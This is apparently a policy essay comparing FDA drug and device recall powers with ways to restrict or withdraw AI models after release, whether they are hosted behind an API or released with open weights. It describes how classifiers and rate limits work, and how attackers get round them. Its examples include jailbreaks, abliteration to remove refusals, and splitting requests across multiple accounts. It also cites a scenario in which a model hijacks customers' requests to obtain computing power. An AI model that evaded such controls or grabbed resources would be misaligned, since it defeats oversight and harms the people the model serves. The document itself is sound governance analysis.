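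The FDA can respond to a danger without removing the drug from the market. It can require new warnings on the label, or a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), which may limit who can prescribe, dispense or take the drug. The company must assess how well the strategy works, normally at 18 months, three years and seven years.

The multiple sclerosis drug Tysabri shows why this middle option is useful. Its makers suspended sales in February 2005, three months after approval, because some patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. Many patients wanted it back, and it returned in 2006 under an early programme of this kind, which limited the drug to registered doctors, infusion centres and patients.

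If restrictions aren't enough, the FDA can withdraw its approval. One ground for withdrawal under the Act is that the drug is "not shown to be safe" when the older evidence is considered together with "tests by new methods", or by methods that did not seem reasonably applicable at the time of approval. The FDA doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous or that the original tests were careless. A similar clause in an AI law would cover the model in the earlier hacking example, whose score rose only because outsiders had built a better scaffold.

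Withdrawing a drug's approval is slow because the company has a right to a hearing. FDA staff proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in October 2020, after a follow-up trial failed to show a benefit, but the approval did not end until April 2023. The health secretary can suspend an approval before holding the hearing, but only if there is an imminent hazard to public health. The secretary used this power against phenformin, a diabetes drug, in 1977.

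Ending a drug's approval makes further sales illegal, but it doesn't remove the drug from pharmacies and homes. The FDA can order recalls of controlled substances, such as opioids, and of biological products, such as vaccines. For most other drugs, it can only request a recall, warn the public, or ask a court to authorize seizing the stock or order the company to stop selling it. Companies usually comply, partly because they need the FDA's goodwill for their next drug.

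To check a recall, the company contacts the wholesalers and pharmacies that received the product and asks whether they got the notice and acted on it. Depending on the danger, it may contact all of them, a sample, or none. The FDA closes the recall when it can reasonably think that the company has removed or corrected the product as planned. The FDA's public entries show whether a recall is ongoing, completed or terminated, but they don't give a completion rate like NHTSA's.

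### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. Its selling point was that it caused fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. Merck then ran a trial called VIGOR on about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, and published the results in November 2000. Patients on Vioxx had fewer stomach problems but at least four times as many heart attacks as patients taking naproxen, an older painkiller.

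VIGOR had no placebo group, so the trial's result could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. The FDA and Merck spent more than a year reviewing the evidence and negotiating over the label, and the new wording came out in April 2002. At that time, the FDA could not simply order a company to change a label or run a new safety trial.

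The answer came from APPROVe, Merck's trial of whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. It compared the drug with a placebo in 2,586 people. Those on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, against 0.78 on the placebo, or about seven extra events for every 1,000 people who took the drug for a year. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004, almost four years after publishing VIGOR, and the FDA never had to use its power to end the approval.

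Seven in 1,000 is too few for any one doctor to notice, but millions of people had taken the drug. In 2005, the FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Even then, experts disagreed about whether Vioxx should stay off the market. In February 2005, an FDA advisory committee voted 17 to 15 that its benefits and risks supported selling it, though Merck never brought it back. Some members evidently thought that patients whom other painkillers didn't help should be able to accept a small risk to their hearts. That argument is weaker for AI models, because a user who accepts a model's risks is often accepting them on behalf of strangers.

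Congress gave the FDA the power to require post-approval studies and label changes in 2007, partly because of Vioxx. If the FDA had had that power earlier, a placebo-controlled trial of Vioxx might have happened sooner, but someone would still have had to order it, recruit patients and wait for heart attacks to occur.

### Medical devices

Medical device makers must tell the FDA when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or when it malfunctions in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 calendar days, but it drops to five working days if the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals have their own reporting duties, so the FDA also gets information from outside the company.

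A company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must also report doing so, within ten working days of starting. This duty matters for software because a correction can be made without moving the device. A company therefore can't lawfully treat a patch for a health risk as routine maintenance and leave it unreported.

The FDA then puts the recall into one of three classes, which it also uses for drugs. Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm. Class III covers products that are unlikely to cause harm. The class affects how widely the company must publicise the recall and how thoroughly it must check the results, so a company has to do far more when it recalls a broken ventilator than when it recalls a product with a misprinted label.

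Most device recalls are voluntary, but the FDA can impose one. If it finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it can order the company to stop distribution and notify doctors and hospitals. The company can ask for a hearing, after which the FDA can extend the order to a recall. The recall can't require individuals to give up their devices, but the company must warn the people at risk. A patient may be better off with an unreliable pacemaker than with surgery to remove it. The recall also can't take devices from hospitals if doing so would be riskier than leaving them there.

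The FDA can also order post-market surveillance, in which a company collects data on the actual use of certain devices, including long-term implants and those whose failure would probably cause serious harm. The company must submit a plan within 30 days of the order and start the surveillance within 15 months. The FDA does not first have to prove that anything is wrong.

In December 2022, Congress created a way for the FDA to approve changes to medical software in advance. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application, explaining how it will test each update and what risks the changes could bring. For an AI program that reads X-rays, the plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals, as long as the new version still finds at least 95% of fractures in a fixed test set. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without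 a new application. Anything outside the plan may need a fresh review. This works well for changes that the manufacturer makes, but it doesn't help much when doctors start using an unchanged program in a new way.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has similar duties with shorter deadlines. Manufacturers have 15 days to report most serious incidents, ten days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. They must also follow a plan for monitoring each device after sale and, for riskier devices, update a safety report every year or two. If a device poses an unacceptable risk, national authorities can require the manufacturer to correct it, and can restrict, withdraw or recall it if the manufacturer does not. These powers are worded much like the EU's powers over AI models, but they cover physical products that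 authorities can find.

| | US vehicles | US drugs | US medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main report | 5 working days after determining that there is a safety defect | 15 days for serious side effects not on the label | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent |
| What the regulator can force | A recall | New warnings, studies, restrictions or the end of approval; a recall only for some products | Surveillance, notification or a recall |
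| Usual remedy | Free repair | New warnings or limits on use; sometimes withdrawal | Correction on site, or removal |
| How completion is checked | Eight quarterly and three annual counts | Checks with wholesalers and pharmacies | Checks with hospitals and other recipients |

### What advocates want to copy

People who call for "an FDA for AI" mostly mean review before sale. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and prominent critic of AI companies, asked Congress in 2023 for an FDA-like regime that would weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. Others have proposed licences for developing models or for running large data centres.

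The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) is one of the most detailed proposals. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop wrote it for the institute, a British research body, and discussed it in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?*. They want developers to bear the burden of proof at approval gates they must pass before releasing a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build products). In Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, their colleague Andrew Strait explains why: "we cannot rely on the goodwill of AI companies".

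The burden of proof matters after release too. Suppose a regulator had approved the model in the hacking example because it solved only 30 of the 100 tasks. If it later solves 55, the developer can no longer show what approval required. The regulator could restrict the model until the developer made a new case, as the FDA can act against a drug that is "not shown to be safe". Without an earlier approval, the regulator would itself have to build the case against the model while the developer kept selling it.

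The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, is more cautious. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) presents the FDA's experience as a set of lessons and "not as a road map". The institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* also argues that officials should evaluate safety and efficacy together, and that AI policy has paid too little attention to whether the products work. This criticism is fair and applies to withdrawals as much as to approvals. The Vioxx committee could weigh heart attacks against pain relief because trials had measured both. A regulator deciding whether to withdraw an AI model would probably have a score for hacking but only the developer's claims about the model's benefits.

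AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* also concludes that the FDA's methods are best suited to finished applications with a known use, such as software that reads scans. It finds "potentially intractable challenges" in applying them to foundation models, because nobody can list all the possible harms in advance, and it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle systemic risk.

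That problem is worse for an approval gate than for a recall, because a gate requires someone to anticipate the harm, while a recall only requires someone to recognise the danger once evidence of it appears. An advocate who accepts AI Now's doubts could drop the gate and copy the vehicle regime, under which companies certify their own products and must report and fix any serious defect they find, at their own cost. That would also be a smaller change to American law. AI Now thought in July 2024 that compulsory checks before release were a distant prospect.

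Such a law would still need parts of the FDA's system, such as the power to order studies. The deadline for reporting a vehicle defect starts only when somebody has decided that the defect exists, so under a similar rule, a developer that never retested its model would have nothing to report. The power to order studies would close much of that gap. If a new scaffold had raised the scores of similar models, an agency could require the developer to test its model with that scaffold, without first having to prove that the model was dangerous.

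## The case for keeping models behind an interface

When a company runs an AI model on its own servers, its customers send requests and get answers back but never receive a copy of the model. The company can therefore attach new conditions to the next request or refuse it. It has no copies to recall, unlike a carmaker that finds a defect and has to reach owners who may ignore its letters.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) made an early case for releasing AI through an interface. It proposed that developers let people use AI systems without handing over the software, so that safe capabilities would be widely available and dangerous ones would not. A cloud interface also makes it harder for users to modify the system. Someone who downloads a model can train away its refusals, whereas an API customer can fine-tune it only if the developer offers that service.

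When a released model proves more capable than assessed, the main attraction of hosting is speed. People can misuse the new capability for a period

$$T = T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{apply}},$$

where the three terms are the time the developer needs to notice the gain, decide what to do, and put the decision into effect. In vehicle recalls, $T_{\text{apply}}$ is often more than a year. For a hosted model it can be minutes. Hosting may also shorten $T_{\text{notice}}$, because the developer can see how people use the model. But a developer can host its model and still spend months arguing about what to do.

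### One request, step by step

Suppose someone attacks a hospital using the scaffold from the earlier example, which raised the number of hacking tasks a model completed from 30 to 55 out of 100. The scaffold divides the attack into small jobs and sends each to the model as a separate request. One request asks for code that exploits a flaw in the hospital's booking software.

The developer's servers first check that the customer's key is valid and that the customer is within its limits. The developer can close an account or lower its limits almost at once, but it may not know who the customer is. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the controls that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had documented by May 2026. All four authenticate accounts and trace requests, which falls short of the full identity checks that banks make. If an attacker works through an app that another company has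 built on the model, the developer may see only that company's key.

A classifier, usually a smaller AI model, then examines the request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. The developer can quickly make a classifier stricter by lowering the score at which it blocks a request, but training it to make a new distinction takes longer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of rewriting a classifier's rules, preparing training data, retraining and testing.

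If the request passes, the server sends it to one version of the model. At this point the developer can choose an older version, turn off tools or shorten the context window. If the older version is already running, the developer can switch to it in the middle of a conversation. Loading a retired version onto enough servers for every customer would take longer, and retraining the current version to refuse exploit requests could take weeks.

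The developer can also monitor the model while it works. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. An output classifier checks the answer itself and can cut it off partway through if it detects exploit code, even when the request looked innocent.

Customers control some filters, so those filters do little to stop a hostile customer. Ansari notes that OpenAI's free Moderation API works only when a customer's program calls it, and that Google lets customers adjust the thresholds for some categories of harm.

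Finally, the server logs the request. The developer can search the logs for earlier uses of the scaffold. It can also connect requests that seem harmless on their own, which matters when a scaffold splits an attack into small jobs. The developer can't recover logs it has already deleted, though it can start keeping more. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, Ansari reports, and some customers can arrange for it to retain nothing. If attackers had been using a private version of the scaffold for four months before its publication, 30 days of logs would cover only the last month. Keeping logs for longer would help investigators but give customers less privacy.

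### Matching the response to the gain

O'Brien and colleagues sort a developer's options into limits on users, frequency of access, capabilities or features, and uses, with shutdown as the last resort. The table adds rollback, rerouting and vetted access, which overlap with these categories but work differently enough to consider separately.

| Tool | Example | Gain in capability it suits | Cost to users |
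|---|---|---|---|
| Limit users | Block suspect accounts, or admit only approved ones | A method known to a few people (blocking) or to everyone (approval) | Innocent users lose access |
| Limit frequency | Cap requests per hour | A gain that needs many attempts or many agents | Slower service, especially for heavy users |
| Limit capabilities or features | Stop fine-tuning; filter answers | A gain from one feature or in one subject | Products that use the feature break; filters block some harmless work |
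| Limit uses | Ban high-stakes applications; stop the model calling outside tools | A gain from connecting the model to new systems | Some customers must redesign or drop their products |
| Roll back | Restore last month's version | A gain from an update | Users lose the update's improvements |
| Reroute | Send hacking requests to a weaker model | A gain in one subject that the weaker model lacks | Worse answers, including on some harmless requests |
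| Vet users | Offer full hacking capabilities only to checked security teams | A gain that helps defenders as well as attackers | Paperwork and delay; small organisations may not qualify |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market | A gain that no narrower measure contains | Everyone loses the service |

O'Brien and colleagues want this range of tools partly so that developers will be willing to act as a precaution. A developer can cap requests overnight and lift the cap in the morning if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

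A cap on requests per minute mostly delays an attacker. The earlier attack step needed 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success, so if the scaffold sends 500 requests per attempt, the attacker needs 11,000 requests. Ansari lists Anthropic's limits as 50 requests a minute for Tier 1 customers and 4,000 for Tier 4. At 4,000 a minute the attacker finishes in under three minutes, and at 50 it takes almost four hours. A cap of five would stretch the attack to about 37 hours, which might be long enough for someone to notice it. But an attacker with ten accounts could finish in under four hours, so the developer also has to stop people from opening accounts in bulk.

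To limit a feature, the developer has to know which one causes the gain. A shorter context window might stop a scaffold that feeds the model a whole codebase, but it would do little against one that gives each copy of the model a small job. Developers can also train a model to avoid a subject, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the capability, so a jailbreak may restore access to it.

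A ban on certain uses won't deter a criminal, and the developer needs identity checks to enforce it even against ordinary customers. The ban makes more sense when the danger comes from honest users, such as a power company that might give a newly capable agent control of equipment nobody has tested it on.

Engineers already use rollback for ordinary faults. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), rollbacks of faulty code and settings made up 15.2% of fixes. In those cases the engineers know that the old version worked. A developer who rolls back a model because of a dangerous capability first has to test the old version with the new scaffold, along with any weaker model that will receive rerouted requests.

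Rerouting can disrupt legitimate work that resembles an attack. Anthropic may send requests for exploits or penetration testing from Opus 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8. For Fable 5, Anthropic warns users to expect high rates of rerouting in cybersecurity, and does not recommend the model for professional biology research. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The earlier release therefore mainly disadvantaged biologists. A retrained classifier later cut biology rerouting by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests.

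API customers also have to do some engineering to handle blocked requests. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes two ways to do this. Anthropic's servers can reroute the request, or the customer's program can resend it. For Opus 5, a customer who has set up neither gets a response with the standard HTTP success code and a stated reason for stopping. A program that doesn't check the reason could treat a blocked request as completed.

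Vetted access lets a developer keep serving the people who most need a dangerous capability. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences, and Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced hacking capabilities. But attackers can still break into a vetted customer's account. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, someone leaks a powerful model, and people use it to defeat the filters on a rival company's even more capable one. The rival considers keeping its service open to approved customers, but decides to remove its own model completely because attackers could use the leaked one to break into the approved accounts.

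### What has to exist before release

A developer that hosts its model can act quickly when it finds a problem, but it loses much of that speed if it starts planning only then. O'Brien and colleagues therefore adapt a four-stage process from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring, execution, and recovery and follow-up. Preparation takes the most work, and the developer should do it before release.

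The developer has to set triggers and decide how to respond to each one. In O'Brien and colleagues' example for biological weapons, the trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless agent that requires similar skills. The developer then calls an emergency meeting. Safety-critical customers keep the current model, and everyone else gets the previous generation until the developer has fixed the problem. This trigger depends on a user doing something alarming, so on its own it would miss a capability that nobody had yet misused. O'Brien and colleagues allow for several thresholds per threat, including capability thresholds.

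The plan should also name the people who can act, and their deputies. Some responses have to be automatic, since blocking a pathogen design is useless once the user has read it. For the rest, O'Brien and colleagues suggest considering shared authority, as at Toyota, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. In another of their scenarios, a model starts hijacking customers' requests to get more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off most customers when more than 3% of answers are unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m. the security staff conclude that somebody has hacked the service, but the chief executive is asleep. The head of the security team consults the playbook and shuts the model down without further approval.

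Contracts can get in the way of such a decision. A developer that has guaranteed a minimum uptime may feel pressure to restore a dangerous model early. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to permit these restrictions, make exceptions to service guarantees, and settle refunds in advance. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover use of its API, already strongly favour the company. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, reproduces a clause in which Anthropic accepts no liability for data or profits that a customer loses through a suspension. Terms like these let a developer act quickly but leave customers to bear the losses. ConductAtlas adds that legal protections for customers in Europe may affect the clause.

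Customers therefore need a fallback, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or a human operator. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI security in critical infrastructure, includes manual fallback and continuity of service among its criteria for handling incidents. A hospital should test its fallback before it needs it, since instructions written for one model may not work with another. If a cloud partner holds a copy of the weights, the developer also needs a contract requiring the partner to apply the same restrictions.

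Companies have been slow to publish plans of this kind. Tech Policy Press (2024) criticised the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for lacking clear, detailed plans for incidents after release. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), a research agenda, still called for tested playbooks on when to revoke API access, freeze fine-tuning or roll back a model.

### From monitoring to recovery

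Once the model is in service, O'Brien and colleagues want the developer to combine regular capability tests with monitoring of requests and answers, reports from outside researchers, and news of incidents. But at 10 million requests a day, a classifier that wrongly flags one request in 1,000 would produce 10,000 false alarms daily, and staff would soon stop taking them seriously. O'Brien and colleagues propose grading the alerts, from ones that staff can easily dismiss up to a "code red".

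In the execution stage, the developer contains the immediate danger and then works on the cause. It might disable one user's account within minutes but need weeks to change the model so that nobody else can do the same thing. It also warns the authorities and other companies whose models may have the same problem, and moves customers who depend on the model to their fallbacks.

Before restoring full service, the developer should test the repair, ideally with outsiders. O'Brien and colleagues set an extremely high bar for redeploying a model found capable of causing a catastrophe. They also want a review of why the original assessment did not detect the danger. Without that review, the developer could repair this model and then approve the next using the same inadequate test.

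### The scenario of the raised limit

O'Brien and colleagues' scenario, in which a raised prompt limit makes autonomous agents practical, also shows how the stages fit together. Start-ups sell the agents to ordinary customers, and some people misuse them. Journalists discover that opposition forces are using the agents to destabilise a small country's government. Separately, it emerges that a network of agents has been stealing trade secrets about US computer chips through hacking and targeted phishing.

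The company's security team learns about this from the press. It already has a playbook for users extending a model's capabilities in dangerous ways. The team's manager alerts the chief information security officer and calls an emergency meeting. After analysing the data, the team restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers on an existing list, such as emergency services. The company emails its customers and contacts safety-critical ones who aren't on the list to discuss other systems they could use. It also informs the US cybersecurity agency and the Frontier Model Forum. Over the next several months, investigators identify the attackers and the company adds narrower restrictions and tracking. It then lifts the limit.

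The response works because the dangerous gain depended on the number of prompts, which the company controls. If somebody had meanwhile built an agent that needed a tenth as many prompts, restoring the old limit would have achieved much less. The company also acted late. Raising the limit had made agents far more useful, and if the company had tested capabilities at the higher limit, it might have found the danger before any journalist did. Restoring the limit could prevent further thefts but not recover the secrets already stolen.

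### Whose hands the controls are in

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a mutual insurance pool, like those shipowners use, that would cover some of a member's losses if it had to withdraw a model. The aim is to make developers less afraid of losing customers to careless rivals. The pool would need rules to keep out companies that want the payout without taking the precautions.

Hosting also gives less protection against opponents with more resources. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling the use of AI models, including account checks, filters, rate limits and suspension. Ansari judged 13 of them adequate against a hostile user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources, and three against one with the resources of a state. These are one researcher's judgments, but the decline is plausible, since a well-funded attacker can afford more accounts and better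 jailbreaks. Ansari found none of the 20 adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Whoever runs the servers applies the controls, so they are of little use if that party doesn't want to apply them or if a thief has copied the weights.

None of this applies to openly released models, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, because anyone with a copy of such a model can use it without an account, a classifier or a limit on requests. They therefore treat control over access as a prerequisite for their other recommendations, and ask policymakers to explore whether they could require it for high-risk models. They accept that there are good reasons to give outsiders more than superficial access to these models, and recommend looking for alternatives to open release that keep some of its benefits, such as broader research into a model's risks.

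## The case for releasing weights that cannot be recalled

If an openly released model later proves more capable than its developer thought, the developer can do very little about the copies people already have. Some advocates of open weights count this as an advantage, because a government can't force a developer to switch off copies the developer doesn't control.

### Why nobody can undo the release

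*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five ways in which open models differ from closed ones. More people can access them, and users can customise them more and run them on their own machines. The developer can't revoke existing copies and, by default, can't see or moderate what people do with them.

Suppose the company in the hacking example had published its model's weights after the score of 30. Within days, people would have copied the file to their own computers, rented servers and other download sites. Limiting who may download the weights doesn't help much. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, but copies soon spread through peer-to-peer networks.

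Users then change the model. Some compress it to run on cheaper hardware, others fine-tune it on their own data or merge it with another model, and many publish the result under a new name. Users can also remove the refusal training, for example by a method called abliteration. A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

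Some attackers won't need to modify the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks. Anthropic, which published the research, competes with Z.ai, so the result needs independent replication.

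How much others can see of a released model's use depends on where the copy runs. If it runs on a private machine, only the user knows about it. A general cloud provider rents out computing power and may not know which model a customer has loaded, but companies that specialise in hosting models do. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with these companies on monitoring. This would cover many ordinary businesses, but an attacker can avoid those hosts.

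When the new scaffold takes the model to 55 four months later, the developer has no control over most of the copies. Attackers can keep using them until defenders have fixed the weaknesses the model exploits, or until a better model makes it obsolete.

### What remains of each response

| Response | On the developer's own servers | For copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Block users, requests or features | Hosting companies may agree to limit some customers or uses |
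| Roll back | Return everyone to an older version | Users may choose an older version |
| Patch | Change the model for everyone | Users may install a safer successor |
| Withdraw | Stop the service | Delisting and ending the licence may slow further spread |
| Recall | Stop the service | The developer can ask people to delete copies, warn the public and help likely targets protect themselves |

Delisting works best in the first hours. After that, the developer has to find copies and derivatives under names it didn't choose, and persuade each site to remove them.

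Ending a licence can stop a bank or a cloud company from using the model, because it has lawyers advising it and a reputation to protect, but criminals will ignore it. Some licences don't give the developer this option. Z.ai, for example, published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that does not restrict how people use the model and has no termination clause.

The people who switch to a safer successor are also mainly those who never meant any harm. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers can't make users install a patch, and that malicious users have good reason to refuse it. Even a willing user may have to redo months of fine-tuning on the new version.

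Public warnings help defenders decide what to fix first, but attackers can also use them to choose which model to download. Warnings can also come late. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July.

Protecting the likely targets is the most useful of these measures because it doesn't require finding any copies of the model. Fasano and colleagues report that vetted defenders given early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The software's owners still have to install the fixes. Defences against a new virus take far longer to prepare, so this measure is much weaker against biological weapons.

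### A safety margin for the model's whole life

A developer can't correct a mistake after publishing a model's weights, so it needs a larger safety margin beforehand. Suppose better elicitation adds 5 points to the model's hacking score every six months. A developer that hosts the model and retests it twice a year needs a margin of about 5 points, plus extra to cover the time it takes to act. If it publishes the weights and people will use them for three years, it needs a margin of 30 points. The model that scored 30 would reach the threshold of 50 after two years and score 60 after three.

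Seger and colleagues warn that users of open weights can fine-tune a model to add dangerous capabilities as well as remove safeguards, so a model that behaves safely in a closed setting may not do so after an open release. A developer's argument that the model lacks dangerous capabilities therefore has to cover any changes that anyone with the weights might make.

An advocate of open weights would reply that a score of 60 in three years may not matter, because attackers will probably have several better models by then.

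### Marginal risk

This reply is a version of the marginal-risk argument, which Kapoor and colleagues set out in detail. They ask how much risk an open model adds to what society would face without it:

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{with release}} - R_{\text{without release}}.$$

A model that gives accurate information about dangerous viruses has a low $\Delta R$ if the same information is on Wikipedia. Publishing a model's weights also adds less danger than it seems if users can easily bypass the API safeguards on a similar closed model.

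Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An analyst describes the threat and the likely attackers, then assesses the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They concluded that those six could not by themselves establish that open models increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

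The framework doesn't always favour release. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws automatically, but considerable for making fake sexual images of real people. Open image models let users with little skill target a specific person, and some ran on an ordinary phone.

The finding about software flaws is now out of date. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the open model of that name built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Anyone applying the framework today would have to start from those results.

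The marginal risk implied by the score of 55 depends on how much the new scaffold improves other public models. If it raises every public model by about 25 points, publishing this one adds little danger. But if it takes this model to 55 and other public models only to 35, this model's marginal risk has risen sharply since the developer published it. An estimate of marginal risk made before release can therefore be too low for the same reason a capability score can.

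The damage a release adds also depends on how soon another developer would publish an equivalent model. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a dangerous model causes expected damage of $500 million a month. Releasing it now adds about $2 billion in expected damage if a rival would publish an equivalent in four months anyway, and $18 billion if the next equivalent is three years away. This argument for release is weakest for the first open model with a new capability, and it can become self-fulfilling if every developer publishes because it expects the others to.

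### The NTIA report

The US government adopted marginal-risk reasoning in July 2024. An executive order had called for a report on open weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, led the work. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of such weights, according to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

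NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, evaluate it, and act if necessary. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists restricting access as one possible action. NTIA also wanted officials to measure how long open models take to match the capabilities of leading closed ones.

Releasing weights that cannot be recalled makes sense if dangerous capabilities appear in closed models early enough for officials to respond. Officials can use the time before an open model catches up to fix vulnerable software or restrict the next release. If they wait until an open model shows the capability, it will be too late to restrict access to the weights already in circulation.

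The warning time has since shortened. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open model was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA as finding it "extremely difficult" to quantify marginal risks and benefits, even with perfect forecasts of performance. The agency also said it could offer relatively little insight into future models. Its report is good evidence that the case for restrictions was weak in 2024, but much weaker evidence about the models of 2026.

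### Scrutiny, defence and competition

The dispute became much more public in July 2026. The Chinese open model Kimi K3 had nearly matched leading US models, and reports suggested that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open weights. Supporters of open weights responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. Meta, Mistral, Google and OpenAI also signed.

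The signatories admit that developers can't control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they think openness may still be one of the most important routes to safety, because many outsiders can examine a model, find its flaws and develop safeguards. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

The case for open weights is particularly strong for reassessment. An outside group with the weights can test the model with a new scaffold, remove its refusals and publish the result without the developer's permission. It can also repeat the test years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Openness can help people notice a capability gain sooner, even though it leaves them with fewer ways to respond. But Kapoor and colleagues caution that weights alone don't guarantee scrutiny. Outsiders may also need the training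 data, for instance, to check whether a model had already seen the test questions.

Defenders also want models that will do what they ask. Hugging Face tried to use closed models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. The models' safeguards wrongly classified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company switched to open models, CBS News reports. A programme for vetted users might have solved this, but a company under attack has no time to apply to one.

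Open weights also put pressure on prices. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes how prices move towards the cost of computing because any company with enough servers can offer the same model. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights will reduce concentration among chip makers and other hardware suppliers. Nvidia, the largest of these suppliers, is among the strongest supporters of open models. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X.

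### Freedom from an off switch

The strongest argument for irreversible release may be what happened in June, when a US export-control directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

A hospital in Spain that had built its records system on Fable 5 would have lost the model overnight because of a foreign government's decision. With downloaded weights, it could have kept the system running. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Ships Its Weights* (2026) notes that the weights on a user's machine "carry no remote switch that can revoke them". Z.ai had already used the American restrictions as a selling point.

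The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions are a greater danger than the security risks of open models. Elizabeth Seger, lead author of the 2023 paper against releasing some highly capable models, now says the clearest argument for open models is preventing mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

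This benefit and the risk both exist because released weights cannot be recalled. If a government could disable every copy used by attackers, it could also disable the hospital's copy. But users could get much of the protection from models well below the frontier, which are usually less dangerous. The dependable model the hospital needs probably doesn't have to be able to build exploits.

### The case against

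Seger and colleagues accept that open-source software has done much good, but doubt that the comparison with AI holds. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, a programmer can usually write a fix and users can install it. A flaw in a model may take a lot of research to understand, may have no clean fix, and can persist in thousands of derivative models. For highly capable models, they expect openness to help attackers more than defenders.

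In 2023, they thought that models had not yet crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks, but that some future models should not be open "at least initially". Those models might become safe to publish later, as safeguards and society's defences improved. Until then, researchers and auditors could get special access through an interface.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a similar position in a statement Anthropic published after the July letter. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denied ever advocating a ban. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he was answering accusations that Anthropic wanted to protect its closed models from competition.

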